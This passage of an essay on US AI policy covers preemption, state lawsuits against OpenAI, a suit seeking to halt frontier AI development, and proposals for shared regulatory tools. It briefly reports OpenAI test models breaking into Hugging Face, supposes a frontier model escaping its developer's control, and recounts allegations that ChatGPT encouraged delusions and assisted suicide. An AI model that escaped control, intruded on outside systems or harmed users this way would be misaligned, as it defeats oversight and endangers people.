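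Anthropic had a reason to want judges involved. That June the government had used export controls to make it withdraw a model from the public, and there was no established procedure for challenging the decision. But the draft would also have protected the company from stricter frontier laws. This fits the suspicion that a company trusted on catastrophic risk can use that trust to shape the law on catastrophic risk, which is a narrower claim than the diversion claim. The draft exempted child-safety laws and some other kinds of state law, so a customer with a complaint about a Claude subscription would have lost little legal protection. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found a similar imbalance in one frontier developer's legislative blueprint, which specified preemption "far more fully" than ways of measuring risk.

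Ferguson's "moat" theory also fits these bills poorly. The Great American AI Act, like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, imposes its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not burden small competitors much.

The industry has gained little from political spending so far. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, as the networks retreated to safe seats in response to public anger about data centres and jobs. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

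### Consumer law against larger dangers

While Congress argued over new laws, state officials and campaigners sued AI companies under existing ones. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press, the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

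The legal idea is close to the one in *Kahn v. Anthropic*, but here a false promise of safety may contribute to a death. If the states win, courts will have to say what a company promises when it calls an AI model safe, and they could build on that answer in a later case about a frontier model that escaped its developer's control.

On 12 November a group of non-profits that included Public Citizen went much further and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. As evidence, they cite the companies' own leaders, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity, in some cases hoping that the warnings would protect them.

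The suit faces serious obstacles. California's Unfair Competition Law, presumably the main law involved, lets private plaintiffs sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California courts can also decline cases that would require them to settle complex economic policy, and deciding how capable an AI model should be allowed to become may well require that.

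The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet the first requirement by showing that it spent staff time responding to the practice. Public Citizen may therefore have to argue that responding to dangerous AI has taken its employees away from other work. That would be a small, documented case of the competition for resources that critics describe, in a consumer organisation that chose to make the trade-off.

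### Agreement without a shared theory

Researchers were arguing for this kind of cooperation before there was much AI legislation. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the split between the two camps was a mistake. They thought the connections between their concerns deserved more attention, because research and rules for today's systems can help with later ones.

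In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone found these labels confusing and separated four differences that people tend to conflate: whether the worry is about existing or more advanced AI, how soon the effects come, how certain they are, and how extreme. An unclear usage quota involves existing technology and a small loss that is immediate and certain, while a pathogen made with a future model's help involves more advanced technology and an extreme harm that is later and less certain. But when OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the technology was at the frontier and the harm was immediate and certain. That incident doesn't clearly fit either "near-term" or "long-term", and the FTC is treating it as a matter of consumer protection.

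*Bridging the gap*, a 2021 paper by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposes that researchers with different views of AI risk cooperate on selected policies without settling their disagreements. It borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

In the campaign against the moratorium, an evangelical pastor and a researcher who fears extinction could oppose the same provision of a tax bill without agreeing about AI. But such alliances are easiest when everyone wants to stop something. To pass a law, the allies must also decide what goes in it, what to concede and whose problem comes first. The September letter suggests that consumers' problems with prices are not the first priority.

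In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher recommended separating the assessment of particular risks from the politics of risk. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe is a separate question from whether a company profits from saying so. They also warned that society may manage neither kind of risk if the two sides cannot talk productively, a result that the 2025 moratorium nearly produced.

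None of the four works is about prices or subscriptions, and they can't show that cooperation helps. The best evidence for that comes from later events. Arvind Narayanan, who publicly disputed the extinction warnings in 2023, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He added that the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

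### Shared tools

Some legal tools can serve both causes, though usually only if legislators design them to. Frontier AI laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, but they define those incidents in a way that excludes ordinary commercial harm. A developer that billed a million customers wrongly would not have to report it. A broader duty would help regulators hear about such problems from the company itself. The ACCC, for example, learned of Microsoft's cheaper plans from customers.

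Under Illinois's new frontier law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock fears that auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble, and auditors of credit-scoring models or pricing algorithms would face the same temptation. The Great American AI Act would have let CAISI license auditors and write conflict-of-interest rules, which other regulators could have copied.

Whistleblower protection already covers much of what consumers need. The June draft protected employees who report a violation of federal law. That would plausibly include someone who told the FTC that their employer was advertising a false quota, though not someone who reported a dangerous but legal training run. A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would close that gap by protecting reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. People worried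 about catastrophe need this stronger law, and consumers lose nothing by supporting it.

Truthful marketing needs no new design, since laws against deception apply to a claim about safety as they do to a claim about quotas.

### Where the two causes compete

Even if the two camps cooperate, work on safety plans and work on misleading prices will compete for the same legal staff in New York and California unless the legislatures pay for more, because each state's attorney general enforces both the frontier-model law and much of consumer law. Auditors are also scarce. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A bank that wants its credit-scoring model checked may have to bid against those developers.

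The two causes compete less directly for money. The $100 million a year that the June draft would have authorised for CAISI is about a quarter of what the FTC requested for 2026. But Congress funds the two through different spending bills, so more for one does not automatically mean less for the other. The $23 million spent on the Bores race would probably not have gone to a campaign about cancellation pages instead.

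Legislative time is the tightest limit. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. One would have required frontier developers to report incidents and accept outside audits, so concern about catastrophe had not moved it ahead of the others.

In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. If that was his real reason, concern about a present harm took time from work on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what critics fear. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again, and their sponsors will compete for places on a new calendar.
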